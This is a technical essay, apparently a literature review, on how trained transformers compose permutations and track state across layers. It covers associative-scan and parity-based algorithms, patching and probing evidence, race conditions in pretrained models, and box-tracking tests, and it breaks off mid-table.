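Merrill and Sabharwal compare their measured 4.8 layers per doubling with the 4 in their proof, and conclude that the trained models use slightly more layers than necessary. But this compares only the slopes. The construction in the proof also needs five further layers, and at the depths tested, the trained models handled many more updates than it guarantees. With 24 layers, the construction guarantees 16 updates, while the best trained model handled about 313. The formula fitted to the trained models requires fewer layers than the construction until the list reaches about 67 million updates.

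The trained six-layer models still composed fewer updates than six layers can with the right weights. They reached about 23 updates with 512 numbers at each position and about 30 with 1,024, while the six-layer scan that Liu and colleagues describe composes 64 exactly with only 12. The scan leaves out residual connections, so its figures may not carry over exactly to a standard transformer. But it is so much narrower that the extra numbers in the trained models may help mainly by making good weights easier to find, rather than by providing space the computation needs.

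If a 24-layer model composes 313 updates with 95% accuracy, we know that a model of that size can do so. If it fails on a longer list, a different training procedure might still find weights that succeed. In early experiments, Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers couldn't learn from long A5 lists at all. They suspect that a model learns little from its errors at later positions until it gets the early ones right. Starting with lists of two updates made the longer lists learnable, without changing what the networks could express.

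## Which algorithm do trained transformers learn?

A trained transformer's accuracy can show that it isn't composing just one update per layer, but to find out which method it uses, we have to look at its internal vectors. Li and colleagues described four algorithms and predicted what patching and probing would find in a network running each one. They then tested these predictions on networks they had trained to compose rearrangements.

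### Four candidate algorithms

The sequential algorithm applies one update to the state at each layer. The parallel algorithm is a constant-depth shortcut, such as the method of signed rotations for S3, but no shortcut of this kind is known for S5. The associative algorithm (AA) is the associative scan, in which each layer doubles the length of the composed blocks.

The parity-associative algorithm (PAA) divides the state into its parity and a parity complement, which is the remaining information needed to identify the state. In its first few layers, the network computes the parity of every state, which it can do by counting odd updates. It then computes the complement with a scan. For three objects, the complement could be the final position of object C. If C ends in position 3, the row is A B C when the parity is even and B A C when it is odd. Li and colleagues know of no earlier proposal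 to compose permutations in this way.

### What patching should find

For their main test, Li and colleagues used pairs of lists that differ only in the first update, a_1. They ran the network on the corrupted list, but at one layer they replaced the vectors at positions 1 to t with those from the clean list. Repeating this for every layer and every t traces how far along the list the relevant information about a_1 has moved. They scored each patch by

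(D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted),

where D is the log-probability of the clean list's answer minus that of the corrupted list's answer. A patch scores 0 if it changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer.

For a list of eight updates, two of the algorithms predict that the patch must cover at least these positions:

| Patch applied after | Sequential | AA |
|---|---|---|
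| Layer 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Layer 2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Layer 3 | 1–4 | 1–8 |

After layer 2 of the scan, position 4 holds a_1 ... a_4, and position 8 reads that block in layer 3. Positions 1 to 3 also contain a_1, but position 8 no longer depends on them, so restoring only those three positions leaves the answer corrupted. With each layer, the necessary prefix grows by one position in the sequential algorithm and doubles in AA.

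In the parallel algorithm, the final position gathers all the necessary information within a fixed number of layers. Before that point, restoring a short prefix is enough. Afterwards, a patch has an effect only if it includes the final position.

For PAA, the prediction depends on whether the two versions of a_1 have the same parity. If they do, the corrupted run already has every parity right and only the complement needs restoring, so the necessary prefix doubles as in AA. If the parities differ, the final position holds the wrong parity after the first few layers. A patch that stops short of the final position can then restore the complement but not the parity, so the network still gives a wrong answer. Averaging over both kinds of pair should give a region where patches have about half their full effect. Neither AA nor the sequential algorithm predicts such a region.

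### What probes should find

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes at each layer to predict the state s_t, or only its parity, from the vector at position t. The predictions for lists of 100 updates, excluding lucky guesses, are as follows.

| Algorithm | States readable after layer l | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | the first l + 1, so 13% after 12 layers | readable along with the state, or not at all |
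| Parallel (S3 only) | all, after a fixed number of layers | readable after a fixed number of layers |
| AA | the first 2^l, so all after 7 layers | readable along with the state, or not at all |
| PAA | the first 2^l, so all after 7 layers | readable at every position after a few layers |

A linear probe can fail to read the parity of a state even when it can read the state itself, which determines the parity, because the probe can only compute weighted sums. Suppose a network represents the six orderings of three objects as the corners of a hexagon, with even and odd orderings alternating. A straight line can separate any one corner from the others, so the probe can read each state, but it can't read parity because no straight line separates the three even corners from the three odd ones.

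### Two kinds of network

For each of S3 and S5, Li and colleagues generated a million different lists of 100 updates. They used 90% for training and kept the rest for analysis. Most of their networks started as Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model pretrained on the Pile, a large text collection. They trained it further for 20 passes through the lists, with the correct state given at every position. They also trained Pythia and GPT-2 models of other sizes, some from random weights.

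The trained networks fell into two groups, one matching the predictions for AA and the other those for PAA. Both groups appeared for S3 and for S5, and changing only the order of the training data could change which group a network fell into. Every network that matched one of these algorithms under patching also matched it under probing. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithm.

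In both PAA and AA networks, the accuracy of the state probe rose roughly exponentially with depth, and deeper layers held the states of longer lists. The parity probe succeeded in early layers of PAA networks, but in AA networks it either never succeeded or did so only at the final layer. In a PAA network trained on S3, the state probe gave the correct state a probability of about 1/3 from around layer 2, even on lists too long for the network to have composed by that layer. This is expected if the vector contains the state's parity and nothing else about the state, since three of the six orderings have each parity.

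When Li and colleagues separated the pairs by parity, the patching results also differed as predicted. In AA networks, the necessary prefix grew exponentially for both kinds of pair. In PAA networks, it did so only when the parities matched. When the parities differed, the results resembled those predicted for the parallel algorithm, and the network computed parity at around layers 3 to 5. Separating the pairs is a stronger test than averaging over all of them, because it checks why the half-effect region appears as well as whether it does.

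Another test replaced the vector at a single position with zeros. In early layers, zeroing any position's vector damaged the answer. In later layers, the positions that mattered were farther apart, as we would expect from a scan. For example, after layer 2 of the eight-update scan, only positions 4 and 8 matter for the final answer.

These measurements were stable for a given network. Patching scores varied little across 200 pairs of S3 lists, and the accuracy of probes trained on ten different subsets of the data had a standard deviation below 0.001. The results are therefore not an accident of the chosen lists, but they don't measure how often training produces each kind of network.

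### Attention to odd updates

PAA networks also have attention heads in the early layers that attend mainly to odd updates. Li and colleagues call these parity heads. They scored each head by the share of list lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd updates than to even ones. The table gives each network's highest score.

| | PAA | AA |
|---|---|---|
| S3 | 90.1% | 3.3% |
| S5 | 83.6% | 5.9% |

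Some of these heads covered only part of the list. For example, one attended to odd updates near the middle and another to those near the end.

These heads are good evidence that PAA networks pick out the updates that determine parity, but they don't show how the networks count them. Attention weights add up to one, so if a head divided all its weight equally among the odd updates and read the same value from each, its output would be the same for three odd updates as for four. The network must get the count some other way, perhaps through the small weight that remains on even updates.

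In AA networks, the strongest attention links form a rough tree. Later layers connect positions that are farther apart, as in a scan. The tree has redundant and crossing links. Li and colleagues suspect these come from several overlapping trees, since the network has to compute the state at every position, not only the last. They show this pattern for three sample lists.

### A prism for three objects

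Li and colleagues also plotted how PAA networks trained on S3 represent the six states near the final layer. The states form a triangular prism, with the even states at one end and the odd states at the other. Each long edge joins an even state to an odd one. A state's parity therefore determines which end of the prism it is on, and the complement determines which edge.

In one pairing they describe, the edges join 123 to 213, 312 to 132 and 231 to 321. If we read the digits as the final positions of objects A, B and C, then C has the same position in both states on each edge. This is the complement in the earlier example.

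Different training runs produced different pairings. Li and colleagues suggest that each may correspond to a different choice of basic moves from which the network builds the rest. The pairings are weak evidence for this, because any pairing would have had a neat algebraic description. Three even states and three odd states can be paired in only six ways. In three of these, the states in each pair share the position of one particular object, and in the other three they share the object in one particular position. The prism is more informative because it means that changing parity shifts the vector in the same direction on all three edges.

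For S5, a plot with parity on one axis and two further directions on the others shows four clusters. A state's cluster depends on where the digit 1 appears in its five-digit code, and codes with the 1 in fourth or fifth place share a cluster. These three directions can't distinguish all 120 states, so the rest of the information must lie elsewhere in the vector.

### Where accuracy collapses

Both kinds of network were nearly perfect on lists up to about the training length, and their accuracy fell steeply on longer ones. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy dropped below 98%, both for the full state and for parity alone. The two lengths were equal in AA networks, while PAA networks still gave the right parity at lengths where they no longer gave the right state. AA networks generally handled longer lists than PAA networks.

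We would expect this difference if only PAA networks compute parity separately. When an AA network composes the updates wrongly, it has no other source for the parity.

We can't infer from the cutoffs how many updates the networks' depth would allow. A scan with one layer per round could compose 4,096 updates in 12 layers, so a collapse just beyond length 100 may be due to the length of the training lists. But a trained network may use more than one layer per round and already be using all its layers at that length. Distinguishing these explanations would require training networks of the same depth on longer lists.

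### Parity first, or everything together

PAA networks first learn to give the right parity over the whole 100-update list. Only then do they learn the states, starting with short lists and then longer ones. AA networks improve on parity and state together, and they tend to learn faster and reach a lower final error.

Earlier studies of how networks learn group multiplication suggest why parity might come first. Most trained small networks to combine two elements. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that several studies found that networks add numbers modulo p by representing each number as a rotation of a circle, and that networks trained on other groups use a generalised form of this method. The generalised form uses representations, which assign a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to composing the elements.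 An irreducible representation can't be split into smaller ones.

Marchetti and colleagues extended this work to lists of k elements. They proved that a two-layer network whose weights start close to zero learns one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the elements are encoded. S3 has three irreducible representations. One assigns the number 1 to every element, another is parity, which assigns 1 to even elements and −1 to odd ones, and the third assigns each element a 2 × 2 matrix. A network that learned parity before the matrices would go through the two phases seen in PAA networks, and would have a similar division into one dimension for parity and two for the rest.

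However, the theorem doesn't apply to the transformers that Li and colleagues trained. A two-layer network of this kind composes the whole list at once, which requires a width on the order of 2^k for k updates, or about 10^30 for 100 updates. The theorem also doesn't explain why AA networks learn parity and state together.

### What decides between AA and PAA

To find out why a network learns one algorithm or the other, Li and colleagues varied its architecture, size and starting weights, and the order of its training data. Size made little difference. The table shows how the other choices affected networks trained on S3.

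| Before training on S3 | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | roughly half AA, half PAA | mostly PAA |
| Pretrained on ordinary text | roughly half AA, half PAA | mostly AA |
| Random weights, then topic-model documents | AA | AA |
| Random weights, then parity | PAA | PAA |

The architectures differ in how they encode position and in whether attention and the MLP run in sequence or in parallel. Li and colleagues mention these differences but don't test which matters.

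The last two rows describe attempts to steer which algorithm the network learns. Networks trained first on the parity task, which is to predict whether a list's product is odd or even, and then on the full S3 task always learned PAA. The same preparation also switched pretrained Pythia models from AA to PAA. Adding a term to the training objective that made parity readable at an early layer, such as layer 3, had the same effect. A network that already computes parity seems to keep doing so when it learns the full task.

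The topic-model documents were lists of 100 S3 elements that had nothing to do with composition. Each document mixed four topics, and each topic favoured certain elements. After training to predict the next element in these documents, the network learned AA when it was trained on composition. A second set of topics gave the same result. Training first on documents of uniformly random elements did not affect which algorithm the network learned, so token prediction alone does not explain the effect.

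This result is harder to explain than the parity one. Pretraining on a topic model led to AA, in which order matters from the start. Yet the best prediction in a topic model depends only on how often each element has appeared, so we might expect this pretraining to favour PAA, which begins by counting odd updates. The experiments show that pretraining can determine the algorithm, but the idea that networks reuse whatever they learned in pretraining doesn't explain both results.

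Li and colleagues also tried training on short lists first, because they expected parity to be less useful there. They trained five GPT-2 networks on the first 10 updates of each list, then on 25, 50 and 100. Two learned AA and three learned PAA, which was similar to the split without this initial training on short lists. After training on 25 updates, all five were perfectly accurate up to that length, but only the two that went on to learn AA could also handle 50.

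The proportions in the table come from a shorter test than the main findings. Li and colleagues noticed that they could tell the two kinds of network apart early in training, so they classified the networks counted in the table by their accuracy at different list lengths after 10,000 training steps, about 7% of a full run. They did not patch or probe each one.

### Do the results identify the algorithm?

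Li and colleagues point out that their predictions are necessary but not sufficient. A network that runs AA should produce the AA results, but another algorithm might produce them too. Belinda Li makes a stronger claim in a July 2025 MIT article, *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios*, saying that "transformers perform simulation by associative scan". The experiments support a more limited claim, that the trained networks resemble one of the two scan-based candidates, AA or PAA, much more than they resemble the sequential or parallel algorithm.

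This limitation comes from comparing a network with a list of known algorithms. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) observes that earlier studies of modular addition and group multiplication also started from an already well-known solution. An unknown algorithm can't be on such a list, though a network that uses one may still produce results that fit none of the candidates.

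Several kinds of scan would fit the results. A network could combine three blocks per layer instead of two, or take two layers for some rounds, and its state probes would still improve exponentially. To compose 100 updates in 12 layers, blocks need to grow by an average factor of only about 1.47 per layer. The prefix results also depend on where the network splits the list. Li and colleagues describe the answer after t updates as depending on position t/2 one layer earlier and t/4 the layer before that, but their pseudo-code gives this pattern only when the length is a power of two. With 100 updates, the necessary prefix under the pseudo-code would be 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 36 and 100 after each of the seven layers. A smoothly rising curve would therefore suggest a scan that divides the list differently.

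There is also no direct test of what the intermediate blocks contain. In a scan, the vector at position 64 after two layers should hold a_61 a_62 a_63 a_64. Li and colleagues trained probes for the state and its parity, but not for blocks that start in the middle of the list. The main patching experiment changes only a_1, so it traces only the chain of blocks that includes the first update. The experiment that zeroes single positions covers the rest of the list, but it shows only which positions matter at each layer, not what information they hold.

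PAA has a larger gap, because Li and colleagues deliberately leave open how the network combines two complements. Their pseudo-code uses only the two complements, which don't contain enough information for S3. Suppose a block's complement is the position to which it sends the object in position 3. An earlier block sends object C from position 3 to position 2, and a later block leaves whatever is in position 3 where it is. The later block could do nothing, leaving C in position 2, or it could swap positions 1 and 2, moving C to position 1.

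The parity of the later block determines which of these it is. The network could compute that parity from the parities of the states at either end of the block, which it has already computed. Each step of a PAA scan would then have to combine two complements and two parities. The same difficulty arises for every way of pairing the six states.

This extra complexity may partly explain why PAA networks do worse on long lists. Li and colleagues describe the combining step as brittle and suggest that it may rely on rules of thumb or memorised cases. If so, "scan" may accurately describe how information moves through these networks but not what they compute at each step.

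The results for S3 also show that trained networks do not always learn the shallowest solution. A PAA network computes the parity of every prefix in its first few layers, which is the first stage of the constant-depth shortcut for three objects. One more stage would give the full state, but the networks used a scan instead. Twelve layers are enough to scan a list of 100 updates, so the networks may not have needed the shortcut.

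### Would other training lead to the same algorithm?

Li and colleagues gave their networks the correct state after every update. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) tested a format in which Python commands shuffle the values of several variables and the text shows those values only some of the time. Transformers learned this task only when the text showed the values often.

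A version of DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture, reliably learned to track the swaps, using a single head. A number β controls how strongly each token changes that head's memory, and the head consistently set β to 2. At that value the change is a reflection, which can exchange two stored values. The network can therefore apply the swaps one at a time, as other recurrent networks can.

*In-Context Algebra* (2025) tested transformers that had to work out a group's products from facts listed in the input. They were nearly perfect when they could copy an answer, recognise the identity element or eliminate the alternatives. They got only 60.2% right when they had to combine known products using associativity, the property a scan depends on.

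In the final version of their paper, Li and colleagues tried the S3 task in English, with sentences such as "Swap positions 2 and 3" and "Rotate the last item to the front". They trained Pythia-160M to give the final order at the last full stop, starting once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. In both networks, the state probe improved exponentially with depth, and patching showed that longer and longer prefixes stopped affecting the output. But the pretrained network resembled PAA and the randomly initialized one looked more like AA, the reverse of the usual result with symbols. The pretrained network also computed the state in much earlier layers than the other.

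This comparison has several weaknesses. It includes only one network of each kind, and the order of the training data can determine the outcome. A swap takes five tokens and a rotation takes seven, so patching the same number of positions in two lists may cover different numbers of updates. The networks were also trained only on the final order, so the task differed from the symbolic one in more than wording. The scan-like pattern persisted when the task was put into English, but pretrained Pythia's tendency to learn AA did not.

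Even in the English version, the network was trained on the task itself. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms for other kinds of state tracking. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that models reading natural-language descriptions gather the relevant information at the last token instead of building up the state step by step.

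## What does the final representation hold when the layers run out?

When a list of updates is too long for a network's depth, the network still gives an answer, based on whatever the last position holds after the last layer. We can derive what that is from the layer-by-layer rules that Li and colleagues wrote out for the sequential, associative (AA) and parity-associative (PAA) algorithms. These results are derived rather than measured, and they assume that each layer carries out exactly one step, which may not be true of a trained network.

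### Stopping each algorithm early

In the sequential algorithm, L layers can compute states only up to s_(L+1), so on a longer list the latest complete state anywhere in the network is outdated.

The newest state the last position can fetch is s_L, because s_(L+1) first appears when the final layer has finished, too late for attention to retrieve it. Suppose a two-layer network reads the eight swaps from the earlier example, which turn A B C D E into A E B D C. Position 3 ends with C D E B A, the row after three swaps. If the last position used its final layer to fetch a state, it would get C B E D A, the row after two swaps.

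The scan in AA leaves a different gap. After L layers, the last position holds

a_(n − 2^L + 1) ... a_n,

the composition of the latest 2^L updates. It lacks the oldest ones, so it holds a partial product and not an outdated state. For the eight swaps and two layers, this is a_5 a_6 a_7 a_8. Applied to the starting row, it gives E C D A B, an order that the objects were never in. Position 4 does hold the complete state s_4, but the last position has no layer left in which to fetch it.

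An experiment by Li and colleagues supports the idea that the last position collects recent updates first and older ones later, so that a network with fewer layers would lack the oldest. The experiment used lists that their networks could handle. They set the vectors to zero at a run of positions ending just before the last one, and found that they could zero longer runs in deeper layers without changing the answer.

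PAA uses its first few layers to compute parity and the rest for a scan. If the scan doesn't finish, the last position has the right parity for the whole list, but its remaining information covers only recent updates. When the updates are uniformly random orderings of five objects, all 60 orderings with the right parity are equally likely even given those recent updates. A guess is then right one time in 60, compared with one time in 120 for a network that stops partway through the sequential algorithm or AA. For three objects, the PAA rate is one in three, which matches the state probe results.

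We could tell these cases apart by changing one update at a time and watching the answer.

| Algorithm, stopped early | What the answer comes from | Effect of changing a_1 | Effect of changing a_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, with a state fetched in the last layer | s_L | changes the answer | none |
| AA | the latest 2^L updates | none | changes the answer |
| PAA | parity of the whole list, and recent updates | only through parity | changes the answer |

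These derivations best describe a network that learned its algorithm on short lists and then reads a longer one. If the training lists are uniformly random and too long, the partial product at the last position doesn't make any answer more likely than another. Preserving it therefore doesn't reduce the training loss, and the network might keep nothing that a probe could recognise.

### Why one missing update can ruin the answer

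Suppose a network has composed 99 of 100 uniformly random rearrangements and is missing one, g. The true product is x g y, where x is the composition of everything before g and y is the composition of everything after it. As g runs through all 120 rearrangements, x g y takes each of the 120 possible values exactly once. Knowing x and y but not g therefore makes the product no easier to guess, wherever g comes in the list.

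Accuracy on such lists should fall from 100% to chance as soon as the network has too few layers to include every update. Li and colleagues saw steep drops consistent with this, but a network with enough layers would show the same drop if it processed a single unfamiliar position incorrectly.

Lists of random swaps are more forgiving, because each swap moves only two objects. Let p_m be the probability that a given object is still in the same place after m random swaps of five objects. There are ten possible swaps, and four of them move the object. If it is already somewhere else, one of the ten brings it back. So

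p_(m+1) = 0.6 p_m + 0.1 (1 − p_m),

and since p_0 = 1, the solution is

p_m = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^m.

A state that leaves out the last m swaps has the same chance of giving the right place for a queried object. It is much less likely to give the whole row correctly.

| Swaps missed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queried object in the right place | 60% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Whole row right | 0% | 10% | 0% | 3.4% |

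The whole row can't be right after an odd number of missed swaps, because its parity is wrong. After two missed swaps, it is right only if the second undid the first.

The same formula applies to a partial product that misses the first m swaps. Such a network applies all the later swaps correctly, but to the object's starting place instead of the place where the missed swaps left it. Since the later swaps are reversible, its answer is right only if the missed swaps left the object where it started. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish an outdated state from a partial product when both miss the same number of swaps. But an outdated state gives wrong answers about objects that moved late, while a partial product gives wrong answers about objects that moved early.

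With five objects, even this gentler decline is over within a few swaps. With k objects, the formula becomes

1/k + (1 − 1/k) × (1 − 2/(k − 1))^m,

which falls slowly when k is large. In a world of 100 objects, a network that missed the last ten random swaps would still place a queried object correctly 82% of the time. The same limit on depth can therefore produce a cliff in one test and a gentle slope in another.

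### What trained networks keep

He and colleagues trained networks with two, four and eight layers on A5, with the correct state as the target at every position. For each network, they found the longest prefix over which accuracy was at least 90% at every position. This length lets us compare the trained networks with the idealised scan.

| Layers | Longest prefix tracked | Idealised scan, 2^L |
|---|---|---|
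| 2 | about 8 | 4 |
| 4 | about 30 | 16 |
| 8 | about 110 | 256 |

The limit for two-layer networks stayed at about 8 updates regardless of the list's length. A two-layer network reading 128 updates therefore has the right state near the beginning of the list but only a guess at the end. The idealised scan predicts this pattern because only its early positions finish before the layers run out.

The length of the tracked prefix doesn't match 2^L. It grows by an average factor of 2.8 per layer with two layers, 2.3 with four and 1.8 with eight. A trained network with few layers must be combining more than two blocks per layer, or using some other method. Each doubling of depth multiplied the prefix length by a little under four, so the three lengths also fit growth nearly as the square of depth. The eight-layer figure may be too low, though, because the comparison used lists of at most 128 updates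 and a fixed amount of training.

On lists of 128 updates, the networks were as accurate as a method that computes the part of the product that doesn't depend on order and guesses the rest. For S5, that method is as accurate as PAA with an unfinished scan. But a network that only counted odd updates, without a scan, would do equally well, so the match isn't evidence for PAA in particular.

### The right reading, but too late

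A network can also answer wrongly despite having enough layers to compute the right state, if another position reads the result too early. In the eight-update scan, position 8 holds the full composition only after layer 3, so a question token that reads it during layer 3 gets only the composition of a_5 ... a_8.

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, studied this kind of failure in pretrained language models. They borrowed the engineering term "race condition", which describes two processes that run in parallel even though one depends on the other finishing first. In a typical prompt, a sentence such as "I am holding a fishing rod" establishes that a later "bank" is the side of a river, and a question follows about whether the bank is a geographical feature. The model has to incorporate the earlier sentence into its representation of "bank" before it uses that representation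 to process the question.

The researchers mainly tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, on three sets of questions. The first set used words with two meanings, the second involved a country that was said to have renamed its capital, and the third gave the gender of a person in some profession. Every item had two yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, and the model had to get both right, so random guessing would score 25%. The model did almost perfectly until the researchers inserted unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell to 50% on the ambiguous words with three inserted sentences, and to 49% on the renamed capitals with one.

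Several tests indicate that the question stops taking in new information about halfway up the network. Attention to the key word was highest in the middle layers. Lepori and colleagues also blocked attention to the clue or to the unrelated sentences, five layers at a time. Blocking the clue lowered accuracy and blocking the unrelated sentences raised it, but only in the first half of the layers. From around layer 20, they could tell right answers from wrong ones by decoding the vector at the last position. In the smaller Gemma-2-2b, which has 26 layers, the corresponding point was around layer 10. Where the question stops taking in information may therefore depend on a model's total depth, and a deeper model may have more layers to settle the meaning of a word.

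They used Patchscopes to follow the word itself. This method copies an internal vector into another prompt and has the model describe it. In one example where the context implied a ribbon, the vector for "bow" still produced a description of a bow and arrow at layer 6, but a decorative knot at layer 8. Across the set of ambiguous words, the unrelated sentences made the right meaning appear at a later layer. In items that the model got wrong, the right meaning was less likely to appear at any layer, so not every error happened because the right meaning appeared too late.

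They then tried to repair the errors in two ways. The first was to copy the word's vector from a prompt without unrelated sentences into the harder prompt. The second, back-patching, was to copy a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position of the same prompt, which makes the meaning available to the question's tokens in earlier layers. Both methods raised accuracy on all three sets, and back-patching raised it by more than 30 percentage points on the ambiguous words.

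Back-patching gives the copied vector a second pass through several layers, so the gain could come from extra computation instead of better timing. Lepori and colleagues tested this by holding the vector fixed at every layer between the layer it was copied into and the layer it came from, so that those layers couldn't process it further. The gain was similar, which favours the timing explanation. The fixed version did worse only for copies into layers 2 and 4, so extra processing sometimes helped as well.

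The evidence for a race condition is stronger than the estimate of how many errors it causes. For every pair of questions, the researchers tried combinations of source and target layers and counted a success if any of them gave both right answers. No single combination achieved the 30-point gain, and copying late vectors into the earliest layers often made the answers worse. With only two possible answers to each question, such a search will sometimes succeed by luck. As a control, the researchers added random noise to the vectors, with many attempts per item, and saw only a small gain. But the noise was only 1% or 5% of the size of the values, while back-patching replaces the whole vector, so the control doesn't fully account for lucky changes.

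### Two facts in the wrong order

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) reports similar timing problems when models combine two facts stored in their weights. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, the model must identify John Lennon and then his spouse, Yoko Ono, though the prompt contains neither fact.

They built 82,020 such queries and, for each model, removed those it could answer without part of the question. They then compared right answers with cases in which the model got both facts right separately but failed to combine them. They used Patchscopes to look for the first layer at which the vector at "Imagine" represented John Lennon. To find where the information first passed from that word to the last position, they blocked attention between the two, seven layers at a time, and also decoded the last position. The table gives the average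 layers, and its last column gives the share of wrong answers that back-patching could correct at "Imagine" and at the last position.

| Model | Layers | Right answers: person found / information passed | Wrong answers: person found / information passed | Repairable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 12.8 | 9.1 / 8.1 | 41% / 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 15.5 | 7.4 / 17.0 | 32% / 36% |
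| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 10.2 | 11.9 / 7.5 | 39% / 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.1 | 29.2 / 20.1 | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 11.9 | 4.9 / 8.1 | 66% / 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 11.2 | 6.3 / 9.3 | 63% / 62% |

For right answers, the person appears on average before the information moves on in all six models. For wrong answers, the order is reversed in three of the Llama models, as would be expected from a race condition. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the information moves on at around layer 7 or 8, but the person appears only at around layer 12.

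The other three models keep the right order even when they answer incorrectly. Biran and colleagues write that the first fact generally comes later in wrong answers than in correct ones, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it comes slightly earlier. The averages cover only the 41% to 78% of cases in which Patchscopes found the person.

Another weakness is that the measure of when information passes uses a looser test for wrong answers than for right ones. A block of layers counted for a right answer if cutting attention there made the answer wrong, but for a wrong answer, any change in the generated text was enough. The looser test may detect an effect in earlier layers, which would make information seem to move sooner in failures than it does.

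The model can fail here even when layers remain, because the second fact has to be stored in a layer that comes after the model has found the first. If the only layers that link John Lennon to Yoko Ono come before that point, later layers can't supply the link. Back-patching returns the vector to the earlier layers so that the model can use what they store. In Llama 2 13B, patches at the last position worked best when they moved vectors from high layers to low ones, as this explanation predicts.

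As in the other experiment, a query counted as repairable if any pair of layers produced the right answer. The answers are names, so a random change is less likely to produce the right one than in a yes-or-no test. Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching preserved 100% of the right answers, but under the same rule this requires only one pair of layers per query that keeps the answer right. They say back-patching isn't practical, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

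### Do states drift upwards?

Mozer and colleagues argue from these failures that, in general, each new state must lie in a deeper layer than the one before. The state therefore moves up the network with each update. Long before it reaches the top layer, the lower layers at later positions are processing each new word without access to the current state.

The argument is sound for a network that computes each state from the one before. In the scan, however, s_5 to s_8 all become complete in layer 3, and s_513 to s_1024 in layer 10. Later states still become complete in higher layers, but the layer rises by one each time the list doubles in length. In the shortcut for three objects, the layer does not rise as the list gets longer.

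Mozer and colleagues allow for such cases, but in their main argument and its diagram, each update still moves the state up one step. They also reproduce a diagram from Li and colleagues as an example of upward flow, though information in those networks moves upwards by a scan-like route rather than one state at a time.

They also conclude too much from the "bank" experiment. They reason that if a model makes errors when only two steps depend on each other, much worse failures in long conversations should be no surprise. But Gemma-2-9b made almost no errors on those two steps until the researchers added unrelated sentences. The experiment shows that distraction can delay a step past the point where another position needs it. It doesn't measure how errors grow with the number of steps, because that number stayed the same.

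The point about lower layers still holds despite these objections, and it also applies to the scan. If the network finishes computing s_1024 in layer 10, later positions can't use it until layer 11. Answering a question about that state takes additional layers, so a network may be able to compose longer lists than it can answer questions about.

### Do later layers correct earlier ones?

If a network first formed an outdated state and then updated it, a probe at a single position should find the old value in lower layers and the new value in higher ones. The "bow" example shows a similar pattern, with the vector moving from the wrong meaning to the right one between layers 6 and 8. But the wrong meaning is the model's default for the word and was never true in the text, so the change corrects a guess rather than replacing an outdated state.

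Tang and colleagues ran a closer test with Llama-3.1-70B and CodeLlama-13B. They gave the models texts describing operations on the contents of boxes, then trained probes at each layer to predict the contents after the final operation and after earlier ones. If the models worked through the operations in order, the oldest state should become readable in the lowest layers and newer states in higher layers. The probe results didn't show this order in either model. The main results cover only examples that the model answered correctly, so they provide little evidence about what its representations hold when it answers incorrectly.

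A change in the decoded answer can also look like a correction when the model has corrected nothing. Lepori and colleagues decoded the last position of their prompts at every layer and compared the scores for "yes" and "no". The lower half of Gemma-2-9b's layers leaned towards "no" and the upper half towards "yes", whichever answer was right. If we looked only at items whose correct answer was "yes", the network would appear to fix an early mistake. The researchers avoided this by comparing items the model got right with items it got wrong, separately for each correct answer.

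In some failures, the last layers seem to contribute to the error. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on dialogues in which a value changes. When the models answered with an old value, a linear probe on the final layer, choosing among 21 possible values, still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. After an adjustment for prompt length, these scores were about 7% lower than for right answers. In Qwen, final-layer attention favoured the old values on these failures, and the difference between wrong and right answers grew in the late layers. A model can therefore represent the current value but retrieve an old one when it answers.

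## Do pretrained language models run out of layers on ordinary text?

Tang and colleagues gave pretrained language models short English texts about objects in seven boxes. Each text gives every object's starting box, for example "the peach is in Box 1", and then lists up to 12 operations. PUT adds a new object to a box, REMOVE takes an object out, and MOVE transfers one between boxes. The text ends with words like "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to list that box's contents. The three models, Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, had no extra training on the task.

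CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers and Llama-3.1-70B has 80, so both have enough layers to apply 12 operations one at a time. They still make many errors. The table gives the percentage of answers that list exactly the right objects.

| Operations on the queried box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, two worked examples | 91.3 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 67.4 | 57.3 |
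| Llama-3.1-70B, no examples | 28.8 | 56.3 | 26.5 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 49.7 | 26.4 |
| CodeLlama-13B, no examples, empty boxes left out | 12.6 | 28.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 9.2 | 12.9 | 2.4 |

In the two lower rows, accuracy is higher after an even number of operations, probably because of how many objects are left. Most boxes start with one object. If each operation adds or takes away one, an odd number of operations leaves the box either empty or with at least two objects. The models often fail to answer that a box is empty, and they often name only one object when it holds two. With worked examples, Llama's accuracy falls most between one operation and two, which is too early for an 80-layer model to have run out of layers at one update per layer.

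Tang and colleagues used linear probes at the last token to test four hypotheses about how the models arrive at their answers. H1 and H2 are alternatives to each other, as are H3 and H4.

| | What the model does | What the probes should find |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | updates all seven boxes as it reads | the location of every object |
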